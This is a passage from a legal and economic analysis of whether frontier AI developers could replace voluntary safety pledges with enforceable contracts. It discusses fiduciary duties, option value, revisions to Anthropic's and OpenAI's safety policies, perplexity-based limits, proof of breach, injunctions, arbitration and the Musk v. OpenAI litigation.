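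The delay mattered because the court considered the agreement voidable rather than void, and lateness can defeat a challenge only if the act is voidable. According to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), the test in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* is whether the company had any lawful way to do what it did. A company can restrict its board through its charter, so a shareholder who thought a safety contract restricted the board too much would probably have to sue promptly.

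### Where a safety contract would fall

Laster lists seven features that help distinguish a governance arrangement from a commercial contract. All are matters of degree, and none is essential. The last column of the table shows how they apply to a contract in which two developers promise each other that they will hold back models that fail an agreed test.

| Feature | Commercial contract | Governance arrangement | The two developers' contract |
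|---|---|---|---|
| Other party | Supplier, customer or lender | Director, officer or shareholder | A rival |
| Basis in the corporation statute | Usually none | Often a specific section | None |
| What the terms control | What the company does | How insiders may authorize it | What the company does |
| What the parties exchange | Goods, services or money | Rights of control | Matching promises |
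| Role of the restrictions | To protect the exchange | The purpose of the deal | The purpose of the deal |
| Usual remedy | Damages | A court order | Probably a court order |
| Duration | Limited, or easy to end | Long or indefinite | Depends on the drafting |

A court would probably treat this contract as commercial, because it is a deal with an outsider about the company's products and does not change the board's own procedures. A contract to hire an auditor is even more clearly commercial, since the auditor provides a service for a fee. The risk grows if the contract gives an outside body an open-ended veto over every training run, because the board would then need permission to carry on the company's main business, as the Moelis board did.

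Some developers are shareholders in their rivals. Google, for example, has invested heavily in Anthropic. A safety contract between them would look more like a governance arrangement because one party is a shareholder in the other, but section 122(18) now covers agreements with shareholders. The statute doesn't release directors from their fiduciary duties, so they would still need good reasons for signing.

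### Ordinary and public benefit corporations

The legal form of two leading developers weakens the objection about shareholders' money. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. That benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

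OpenAI took the same form in October 2025. Its earlier structure gave a nonprofit control, capped investors' returns and required managers to put safety ahead of profit (Weiss 2026, *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors, and the company made safety commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

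The other leading developers are ordinary corporations or belong to one. Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed Delaware corporation. Meta is also listed, and was a Delaware corporation when one of its shareholders lost in McRitchie. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had given up that status by May 2024. It became part of SpaceX in February 2026, two years after SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas.

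Public benefit status allows directors to favour safety but requires very little of them. The law treats them as having balanced the three interests properly if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if someone of sound judgment could approve it. A board could choose the faster and riskier plan after careful discussion and still meet that standard. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, they would need to own $10 billion worth.

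If duties to shareholders were the main obstacle, Anthropic and OpenAI should have been the first pair to sign a binding safety contract. By early December 2026 they had publicly signed none, although both had promised embedded evaluators. This suggests that relaxing directors' duties isn't enough. It doesn't show that those duties have no effect, because antitrust risk and other worries apply to Anthropic and OpenAI as much as to Google.

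### Investors who sue over safety promises

Directors must also consider what their company tells investors. Under US securities law, investors can sue over a false or misleading statement that matters to the value of their shares. Private companies can face these claims too, but listing makes large class actions much easier. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the Supreme Court allowed investors in actively traded shares to rely on the market price, so they don't each have to prove that they read the statement. A company going public can also be liable for a serious error in its offering documents, even if the error was honest.

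Safety claims can expose a company to costly legal action. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Sneider (2026), in *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era*, counts 15 securities class actions related to AI in 2024, more than twice the number in 2023, and 12 in the first half of 2025. The AI suits are weak evidence about safety contracts, because investors in such cases typically complain that a company exaggerated its AI products.

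A developer that honestly means to delay unsafe models doesn't commit fraud merely by changing its mind later, but it may mislead investors if it keeps saying that it follows the policy after it has stopped. Lawyers therefore prefer "we aim to test every model" to "we will test every model". They prefer this wording in both pledges and contracts, but only a contract needs firm terms. A listed company must also generally disclose a major contract outside its ordinary business within four business days, and disclose again if it ends the contract early. For a pacing contract, this disclosure would give antitrust plaintiffs a public record of the deal.

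### Why lawyers would ask for a way out

Directors' duties rarely forbid a safety contract that the directors consider legal and good for the company, but they give the company's lawyers reasons to make the contract easier to leave. Merger agreements often contain a "fiduciary out", which lets directors change course if their duties require it. In Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare (2003), a divided Delaware Supreme Court refused to enforce a merger deal partly because it had no such clause.

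An ordinary commercial contract doesn't need a fiduciary out, and a company normally still owes damages if its directors decide that breaking a contract is worth the damages. But a pacing contract would be new, and a mistake could make a developer fall behind in the race. A cautious lawyer would probably ask for a fixed term, a cap on damages, and a right to leave if a company outside the contract pulled ahead. If the lawyer also insisted on the board's right to leave whenever it judged this best for shareholders, the contract would bind the developer little more than a pledge does.

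## The view that developers choose pledges to stay free to revise them

A company's lawyers might want a way out of a safety contract so they can protect the board. Its researchers might also want a way out, because they don't know which safeguards will still make sense in two years.

In the benign form of this view, knowledge about AI changes too fast for fixed rules, so a responsible developer keeps its promises open to revision. In the critical form, developers want the freedom to drop a promise once it works against their interests. Either motive would lead developers to choose pledges over contracts, so telling the two apart requires looking at what developers have revised and why.

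### The value of being able to change course

Suppose a developer can adopt a safeguard now, before anyone knows how well it works. The safeguard has a 0.6 probability of proving useful, in which case it is worth 10, counting the benefits to everyone, and a 0.4 probability of proving useless, in which case it causes a loss of 12 from delays and wasted work. If the developer drops the safeguard as soon as it learns whether it is useful, the result is 0.

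| Type of promise | Result if useful | Result if useless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Pledge, dropped only if the safeguard is useless | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Pledge, also dropped half the time if it is useful | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Pledge, also dropped 90% of the time if it is useful | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

A developer that drops only useless safeguards gets 4.8 more from a pledge than from a binding promise. Economists call this difference option value, the value of being able to decide later, when the developer knows more.

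Critics expect developers to drop useful safeguards as well. Much of the benefit of 10 may go to people outside the company, while the developer pays for the delay, so a useful safeguard can still be bad for business. If competition makes the developer drop a useful safeguard with probability q, the pledge is worth 6(1 − q) on average. The binding promise is better when q is above 0.8.

That threshold depends heavily on how likely the safeguard is to work. If the chance is 90% instead of 60%, the binding promise is worth 7.8 and the ideal pledge 9, so the binding promise is better if the developer would drop useful safeguards more than about 13% of the time. If the chance is below about 55%, the binding promise is worse than no promise at all.

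Flexibility is therefore most valuable for untested ideas and much less valuable for measures that almost everyone expects to remain useful, such as protecting model weights from theft or reporting serious incidents. A developer that only wanted room to learn could make binding commitments on those measures and keep the rest non-binding. Uncertainty about the future also doesn't stop developers from signing long, rigid contracts for computing power.

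### Incomplete contracts

A contract is incomplete if it leaves open what the parties must do in some situations that might arise. Nearly all long contracts are incomplete, because nobody can list every future event and negotiating over unlikely ones takes time and money.

Rigid terms can force the parties to do something pointless after circumstances change. But if the terms are easy to reopen, each party may hesitate to invest in reliance on the deal. Robert Scott explains in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* that parties can't easily write a contract that both encourages worthwhile investment and adapts to change. Economists have designed contracts that would do both, but these depend on courts that work perfectly and cost nothing to use.

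Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows how quickly a safety rule can become outdated. The first version, from September 2023, called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a trained model. In October 2024, Anthropic changed this to six months because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, since they might miss new dangers.

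If Anthropic had put the original schedule in a contract with OpenAI, it would have needed OpenAI's consent to change it. A customer and a supplier would usually agree to drop a pointless duty, because it wastes money that they could share. But a rival might prefer to keep the duty in force if it slowed the other company down more than itself. The longer interval also saved Anthropic work, though, and outsiders can't easily tell how much that influenced the decision.

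### Why companies with access to courts rely on trust

Other businesses also make promises that they don't expect a court to enforce. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly about manufacturing in Wisconsin. Companies usually agreed clearly on what they were selling and for how much, but often gave little thought to what would happen if something went wrong. They also rarely sued. None of the 12 purchasing agents and ten sales managers he asked had been involved in a contract case that went to trial.

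Some companies didn't have an enforceable contract. One company printed its customers' designs on packaging, which it then couldn't resell. It checked its orders from several days in each of four years and found that in 59.5% to 75% of them, depending on the year, the two sides hadn't agreed on terms or hadn't formed a contract. Seven of Macaulay's interviewees regularly used a type of supply agreement that was probably unenforceable in Wisconsin. Three were company lawyers who knew this, and none of the seven thought it mattered.

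Macaulay found that these companies had other ways to protect themselves. A buyer could test the goods, split its orders between two suppliers, and stop buying from one that let it down. Some businessmen also worried that under a detailed contract they would have to perform their side to the letter and lose their "flexibility".

Macaulay called his study preliminary and warned that the sample might be biased. It included 17 machinery makers but no producers of food or textiles. The sociologist William Evan argued in a published comment that Macaulay had given too little weight to bargaining power. A small supplier may rely on trust because its largest customer refuses to be bound.

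Scott's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Indefinite Agreements* (2003) is about people who leave their agreements vague on purpose. In a classic case, Varney v. Ditmars (1916), an architect had promised an employee a "fair share" of his profits, and New York's highest court found the promise too vague to enforce. Scott examined recent decisions on similar agreements and found that courts still often refused to enforce them. Many of the parties could easily have chosen a precise measure, such as a percentage of profits, so he concluded that the vagueness was deliberate.

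To explain why parties choose vague terms, Scott drew on laboratory experiments in which many people repaid fair treatment at their own expense, even when dealing with strangers. Parties who expect this from each other may do better with a vague promise than with a precise one backed by penalties. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, extend the idea to states and cite some evidence that the threat of coercion can crowd out voluntary cooperation. Geis, in *An Embedded Options Theory of Indefinite Contracts*, explains the choice by option value, since a vague term lets the parties settle the details when they know more. Court cases can show that people choose vague terms, but not how often such terms work, because the successful agreements never reach a court.

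### How formal contracts affect informal promises

Companies can also combine enforceable contracts with self-enforcing agreements. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) presents a mathematical model of an employer that can offer two kinds of bonus. A court can enforce a bonus based on something measurable, such as the number of items a worker produces, but not one based on the employer's opinion of the worker's overall contribution. The employer will pay that informal bonus only if the workers' trust is worth more to it than the money. The informal bonus is therefore a relational contract, an understanding that lasts because both sides value their future dealings.

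Suppose the informal bonus is $10,000 and the employer earns $30,000 a year when workers trust it to pay. If it refuses once, they stop trusting it, and it earns only $20,000 a year using the formal bonus alone. Refusing saves $10,000 once but costs $10,000 every year afterward, a loss worth $100,000 today at an interest rate of 10%, so the employer pays.

Now suppose a better way of measuring output raises what the employer could earn from the formal bonus alone to $29,500. Refusing to pay the informal bonus then costs the employer only $500 a year, or $5,000 in present value, so it would rather keep the $10,000. The workers foresee this and no longer respond to the informal promise. The improved formal contract therefore leaves the employer with $29,500 instead of $30,000.

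A better formal contract can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the employer earns $900 a year and would have to close if it lost its workers' trust. Its future earnings are worth $9,000 today, less than the $10,000 it could save by breaking its word. If better measurement raises its earnings to $2,000 a year, those earnings are worth $20,000 and the employer keeps its promise.

These results are mathematical, and the case studies in the 1993 working paper show only that the behavior of some companies is consistent with them. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, for example, paid workers by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on managers' opinions of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

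### Whether the same conditions hold among rivals

The companies Macaulay studied and the employer in the model each gain when the other party to their agreement succeeds. A supplier wants its customer to stay in business and order again, but a frontier developer might gain customers if a rival failed.

Developers deal with one another repeatedly. They release new models every few months, and their executives know each other. A developer that broke a pledge could expect the others to react, though this matters less if it expects to win the race soon.

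Mutual gain is less certain with joint restraint than with a sale. The buyer and seller of a machine can both see that the sale leaves them better off. Joint restraint also leaves each of the five developers in the earlier example better off, but only because all of them value the reduction in risk at 4. A developer that thought the danger was exaggerated might see no gain.

Macaulay's account also suggests that companies would want a contract for the most serious safety promises. His interviewees tended to use detailed contracts when the work was long and complex, or when a failure could do great damage. He expected airlines, for example, to demand carefully defined, legally enforceable promises from aircraft makers. Holding back dangerous models is also long and complex work in which a failure could do great damage, and a rival can't check that the promise is being kept as easily as a buyer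 can test a machine part.

In the model, a developer's incentive to keep an informal promise depends on what it would have left if trust broke down. Suppose two developers sign a contract to exchange incident reports and also promise informally to delay dangerous models. Each has less to lose by breaking the promise if the reports are valuable enough by themselves than if the contract is worth little without the promise.

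### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the largest revision to its safety policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap for its safety work, but describes the targets as public goals, "not hard commitments".

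Anthropic retained two promises to delay highly capable models, both of which depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make a strong argument that they have contained this risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic judges whether these conditions hold, and it warns that it will often lack the information to be sure.

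Some of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the revision support the benign view. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

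Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had acted more slowly than it hoped and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. RAND, a US research institute, considers it "currently not possible" to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers. In the policy, Anthropic describes the new approach as "driven by a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

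On this argument, pausing alone is a useless safeguard, and Anthropic was right to stop promising it. Critics can reply that any developer under competitive pressure could say the same, and that people valued the old pledge because it didn't depend on what rivals did. The argument also explains only why a developer wouldn't bind itself alone, not why developers don't sign a contract with each other that could release each of them if another broke it.

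Anthropic revised the policy before reaching the levels where it expected the safeguards to be hardest to achieve. It announced the change openly instead of waiting until it had to break the promise. But this also meant that Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause before the pledge had been tested under the most difficult conditions.

An earlier revision fits the critical view better. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed attacks by sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to cover. It explained that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk significantly. Later that month, it put the standard into force for the first time. The explanation may be correct, but a company that wanted an easier standard would also have changed it just before having to meet it.

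The policy still influenced what Anthropic did. The company reports that it developed better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content to meet its own standard. Macaulay described how a sales manager could use a contractual promise to a customer to win an argument with the engineering department. A safety team can use a public pledge in the same way, but a contract would strengthen its argument because managers couldn't remove the obligation by rewriting a policy.

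Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), points out that the company could always revise its policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. He acknowledges that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". If he is right, the policy had always allowed a change like the February revision, and rivals never had a firm promise to rely on.

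By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had issued four more versions. Under version 3.0, the board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to give earlier notice.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI has stated in advance one situation in which it might relax its rules. Under the April 2025 update to its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

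In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI set four conditions for adjusting its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The main danger is that one careless developer could lower standards across the industry, because each company that relaxed its rules would give the next a reason to do the same. OpenAI's conditions would slow this but might not stop it, because a company can become much less safe than before and still be slightly safer than its worst rival.

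The clause is still narrower than a general right to revise, because it names a triggering event and requires a public announcement. Two developers could put a similar clause in a contract and let an outsider decide whether the event had happened. OpenAI instead judges all four conditions itself and can rewrite them.

Both companies also keep these policies separate from the documents they write to meet legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company will keep developing the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go beyond the law and use different definitions. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. These differences are a plausible practical reason for the separation, but it also makes promises that go further than the law easier to revise. Antitrust law can't explain the separation, since a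 company's own safety policy isn't an agreement with a competitor.

### Partial commitments

A developer could accept some obligation without giving up all its freedom, for example by adding a sunset date, on which the contract ends unless the parties renew it. Suppose the costs and benefits of the safeguard in the earlier example are spread evenly over four years, and the developer learns in the first year whether it works. A contract that binds only for that year cuts the waste on a useless safeguard from 12 to 3, and the average cost of being bound from 4.8 to 1.2. But the developer can then drop a useful safeguard too, and rivals who know when the contract ends can prepare to race as soon as it does.

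An agreement can require notice of withdrawal instead of setting a fixed end date. Canada, for example, had to wait a year after announcing that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol. A developer that had to give six months' notice before dropping the safeguard would waste 1.5 if the safeguard proved useless, or 0.6 on average, but its rivals would have time to respond.

A notice period could remove the reward for leaving. In the example of the five developers, one that abandons restraint gets 16 for a year while the other four continue. If it had to give a year's notice and the others would leave on the same day it did, its payoff would go straight from 10 to 0. A court would only have to enforce the notice period. This wouldn't help if a developer cheated in secret, or if the other four preferred to continue without it.

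Developers could also agree to pay a fee for leaving. The purchasing agents Macaulay interviewed expected to be able to cancel an order by paying the seller's main expenses. With a fee of 5, a developer would still drop a useless safeguard to save 12, but it would keep a useful one unless dropping it brought a gain of more than 5. The fee would be hard to set, because the gain from leaving could grow quickly as a race got closer.

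Alternatively, an outside arbiter could decide when to release a developer from its promise. If the arbiter decides wrongly 10% of the time, the promise in the safeguard example is worth 4.92 on average. This is better than an ordinary pledge if the developer would otherwise drop useful safeguards more than 18% of the time.

An arbiter that accurate would need to know the developer's models well without depending on the developer for its income. Embedded evaluators might learn enough. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers can criticize the company's risk reports and check whether it follows its procedures, but they can't prevent it from changing the policy. Anthropic could sign a contract that required an arbiter's consent to weaken a safeguard but not to strengthen one.

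## The view that courts could not enforce a safety contract well

A contract could require a developer to get an arbiter's consent before weakening a safeguard, but it would work only if someone could make the developer comply. Sceptics doubt that courts could. If they are right, such a contract would add little to a non-binding pledge.

Suppose the five developers in the earlier example sign a contract that says, "No developer shall train a model beyond capability level X until safeguards Y are in place." A year later, Developer B believes that Developer A has broken the contract, and sues. Assume that A can't defend itself by arguing that the contract is illegal under antitrust law.

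### Whether the terms are definite

B has to show that a court can tell what A promised. In Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher (1981), a shop's lease let the tenant renew at a rent "to be agreed upon". New York's highest court refused to enforce the renewal, because the lease had no method for setting the rent and the parties hadn't agreed to accept an outside standard or a third party's decision.

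The sample clause has the same gap if X means something like "able to do most of an AI researcher's work". The developers could instead name a test and a score, along with the tools and time the model gets, since these can greatly change the result. But as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out, developers often learn what a model can do only after building it. A could break the promise by accident, discovering only after a training run that the model is past X.

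Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, avoids this problem because a developer can work it out before training starts. The contract could also copy wording from existing law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But a fixed cap becomes less strict as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result halves each year, then in three years a cap of 10²⁶ will allow a model that would take 8 × 10²⁶ today. The contract could lower the cap every year, but the developers would have to guess in advance how fast methods will improve.

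Safeguards Y are harder to define, because some of them don't exist yet. The developers could agree to let an outside expert decide whether the safeguards are good enough, an arrangement called expert determination. Buyers and sellers of companies often use it to have an independent accountant settle disputes about the final price, and courts rarely reopen the decision. But the accountant applies established accounting standards, while an AI evaluator would have far less guidance, so the developers would be giving the evaluator much more power.

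### Pachocki's proposal for a common limit

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a way to measure X. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they reach "a certain concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI. His proposal has the same structure as the sample clause.

The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that wasn't in its training data. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave that token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

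| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with the score |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could converse fluently |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could reason usefully step by step |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A later OpenAI model that produced groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities that he can't yet name |

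(The percentages are geometric averages and assume natural logarithms.)

Perplexity has advantages as a contract term. Developers track it during training, so A could stop at the limit. They can also forecast it. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final score on OpenAI's own code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit doesn't loosen when better methods produce a stronger model from the same compute. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, made a similar point in a reply that thezvi quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

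Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, that small gains may matter more as models approach it, and that the score doesn't correspond to any particular task. For a contract, the biggest problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It misses improvements developers make later, such as training the model to reason. As thezvi notes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that time. This may be why Pachocki wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

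Comparing developers is also difficult. OpenAI's published scores measure how well its models predict OpenAI's internal code. Microsoft used the same test data, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Their scores are comparable because both companies also split text into tokens the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said developers that split text differently might have to report bits per byte, which measures prediction per unit of text instead of per token. Rivals without Microsoft's close ties to OpenAI would need a test set that none of them controlled.

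A binding limit would also give developers a reason to make a model look worse than it is, whereas at present they try to lower its score. A could, for instance, leave most computer code out of pretraining and teach the model to program afterwards. An auditor would therefore have to inspect the training data as well as the result.

In *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, Rosario (2026) reported that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start. He also didn't name a verifier or a penalty. His example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning, which is about as vague as safeguards Y. He was proposing an industry standard, not a contract, but a good standard could later supply the definitions that a contract needs.

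### Proving the breach

Economists distinguish between what the parties to a contract can observe and what they can prove to a court or arbitrator, which is called verifiable. B might learn from an engineer it has just hired that A trained a model past the limit. B has then observed the breach but may struggle to prove it, especially if the engineer signed a confidentiality agreement with A.

A lawsuit would help, because each side in a US case can demand the other's internal documents. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding promise to be a nonprofit, this process uncovered the private notes of Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* reports that Brockman wrote in 2017 that he didn't want to claim they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".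 A rival that relies on a pledge has no comparable right to see such notes. But B needs more than a suspicion to get this far, since a court will dismiss a complaint that doesn't plausibly describe a breach.

The contract could make proof easier by requiring each developer to keep training logs and show them to an outside auditor. It could also require the arbitrator to assume a breach if A refused access. A large training run would be hard to hide from an auditor who could see A's data centres and electricity bills. But extra training that made an existing model much more capable would need fewer chips and might escape notice.

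Test results are also uncertain. If the limit is a score of 50% on a test of 400 tasks, chance gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The developer of a model that scores 52% could therefore argue that its true ability is below the limit. The developers could prevent this argument by agreeing that the measured score triggers the obligation, whatever the model's true ability, and by fixing the number of attempts.

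### Who may sue

B can sue because it signed the contract, but it may not want to. It might prefer to drop its own restraint, or it might have broken the contract too. The general public would suffer most from a disaster, but they didn't sign the contract.

Courts are reluctant to let the public enforce other people's contracts. In H.R. Moch v. Rensselaer Water (1928), a water company had a contract with the city of Rensselaer to supply water to its fire hydrants. A warehouse burned down, allegedly because the company didn't provide enough water. New York's highest court refused to let the warehouse's owner sue, because the contract didn't show that the company had meant to accept liability to every member of the public.

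The developers could avoid this result by naming a third-party beneficiary, an outsider with a right to enforce the contract. They might choose a safety nonprofit and let it ask for an order to stop training. They would not let it seek compensation on behalf of the whole world, since no developer would accept unlimited liability. The contract would also have to say that the developers can't cancel it without the nonprofit's consent. Even then, the nonprofit could have trouble in federal court, where a plaintiff must show a concrete injury of its own. Giving the nonprofit a right to arbitrate would avoid that requirement.

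### Damages, agreed sums and escrow

B has to prove its loss as well as the breach. If A's model has caused no disaster, B's main loss is probably the customers who switched to A, and some of them would have switched anyway. In Kenford v. County of Erie (1986), a county broke its promise to build a domed stadium, and the company due to run it claimed 20 years of lost profits. New York's highest court refused to award them because nobody could estimate them with reasonable certainty. If A's model does cause a disaster, the loss may be far more than A can pay.

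The developers could avoid this problem by agreeing on damages in advance, which US courts are more willing to accept when the actual loss would be hard to prove. But a court could still strike down the agreed sum as a penalty if it were as far above the harm as the fine of 60 in the earlier example.

English law gives the parties more freedom to set the sum owed for a breach. In ParkingEye v. Beavis (2015), a driver who had overstayed his free parking by 56 minutes challenged a charge of £85. The UK Supreme Court upheld the charge, though the overstay had caused the operator no direct loss, because the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available and the sum wasn't out of proportion to that interest. Developers have a much stronger interest in preventing a disaster, so they could reasonably choose English law for their contract.

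The developers could also put money in escrow with a neutral institution, such as a bank, that would pay it out under agreed conditions. If an auditor certified that A had crossed the limit, the bank would pay A's deposit to the other developers. They wouldn't have to collect from a company that was bankrupt or abroad, and A would have to go to court to get its money back. A could still argue that losing the deposit was an unlawful penalty, so escrow makes collection easier but doesn't remove the legal limit on the sum.

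Deposits are expensive for companies that need cash to build data centres. Suppose each developer deposits $2 billion in escrow, where it earns 4% a year, and raising that money from investors costs 12% a year. The deposit then costs each developer $160 million a year, even if nobody breaks the contract.

### Stopping a training run in time

B would probably rather stop A's training run than collect money after it. Courts are more willing to forbid an act than to supervise work. In Lumley v. Wagner (1852), an English court couldn't make the singer Johanna Wagner perform at the theatre that had hired her, but it forbade her to sing for the theatre's competitors. The sample clause also forbids an act, so it suits an injunction better than a promise to do good safety research would.

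Speed is a bigger obstacle. A full trial can easily take longer than developing a new model, so B would have to ask for a preliminary injunction, which stops the conduct until the trial. Musk asked for one to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025, calling such an order "extraordinary and rarely granted", according to Courthouse News' *No injunction for Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025). She considered the merits a "toss-up", and said the founders' emails didn't meet the high burden of proof without a contract or gift document setting out the terms. She offered an early trial on the central claim, but thought the whole case wouldn't be ready until 2027 or 2028.

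A signed contract with a clear limit would put B in a stronger position than Musk's. The contract could state that a breach would cause irreparable harm, although a judge wouldn't have to accept this. B would also usually have to provide security, so that A could recover its losses if the injunction turned out to be a mistake. That security could be very large, because the injunction could leave A's data centres idle and delay its product.

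Arbitration can be faster. International Chamber of Commerce rules let a party ask for an emergency arbitrator, who normally has to decide within 15 days of receiving the file. The developers could also choose arbitrators with technical training and keep their trade secrets out of public hearings. But if A ignored an emergency order, B would still need a court to enforce it, and some countries' courts are less willing to enforce such an order than a final award.

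After the training run, a court could still forbid A to release the model or order A to delete it. Similarly, a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. But if A had already published the model's weights, copies would be on computers all over the world and no order could recall them.

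### Developers who never signed

However it is drafted, a contract does not bind a developer that has not signed it. In the essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic says a meaningful pause needs well-resourced developers "in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions.

Arbitration can make a safety contract enforceable against a foreign developer, but only if the developer agreed to arbitrate. More than 170 countries, including the United States and China, have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. A Chinese court could therefore enforce an award against a Chinese developer that signed the contract, although it could also refuse on grounds of public policy, as an American court could.

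A clause could release the signatories if an outsider passed the limit, but it would work only if they could detect the breach. Some developers publish their models' weights, and if these include the pretrained version, anyone can measure its perplexity without the developer's consent. Outsiders who keep their models secret would be much harder to monitor. Even if the signatories could detect a breach, the clause would keep them from falling behind only by ending their restraint.

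### Musk v. OpenAI

Courts have had few chances to enforce AI companies' promises about safety or the public good. The best-known attempt to enforce such a promise is Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and argued that its founders had promised to keep it a nonprofit. At a hearing, the judge asked why he had no written contract and said this was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025).

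The founders' emails show why the missing contract mattered. In September 2017, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment" to stay with it as a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". The two could disagree about whether this reply was the commitment Musk had asked for or only a description of how Altman felt.

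Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, rejected Musk's claim that the emails were an express contract (one stated in words), but let him proceed with a claim that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract. She also dismissed his false advertising claim, partly because he had helped write the public statements he said had misled him. A developer that helped draft a joint safety pledge could face the same problem if it later claimed that a co-signatory had deceived it.

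Musk dropped the contract claim in October 2025, so no jury considered it. The judge had made him choose between that claim and one for unjust enrichment, which alleges that someone has unfairly kept a benefit. The unjust enrichment claim went to trial with another for breach of charitable trust. The judge had allowed Musk to bring the trust claim himself, as a donor, rather than leave it to the state's attorney general. The charitable trust therefore gave a private person a way to enforce a promise meant to benefit the public, but only because he had donated to a charity.

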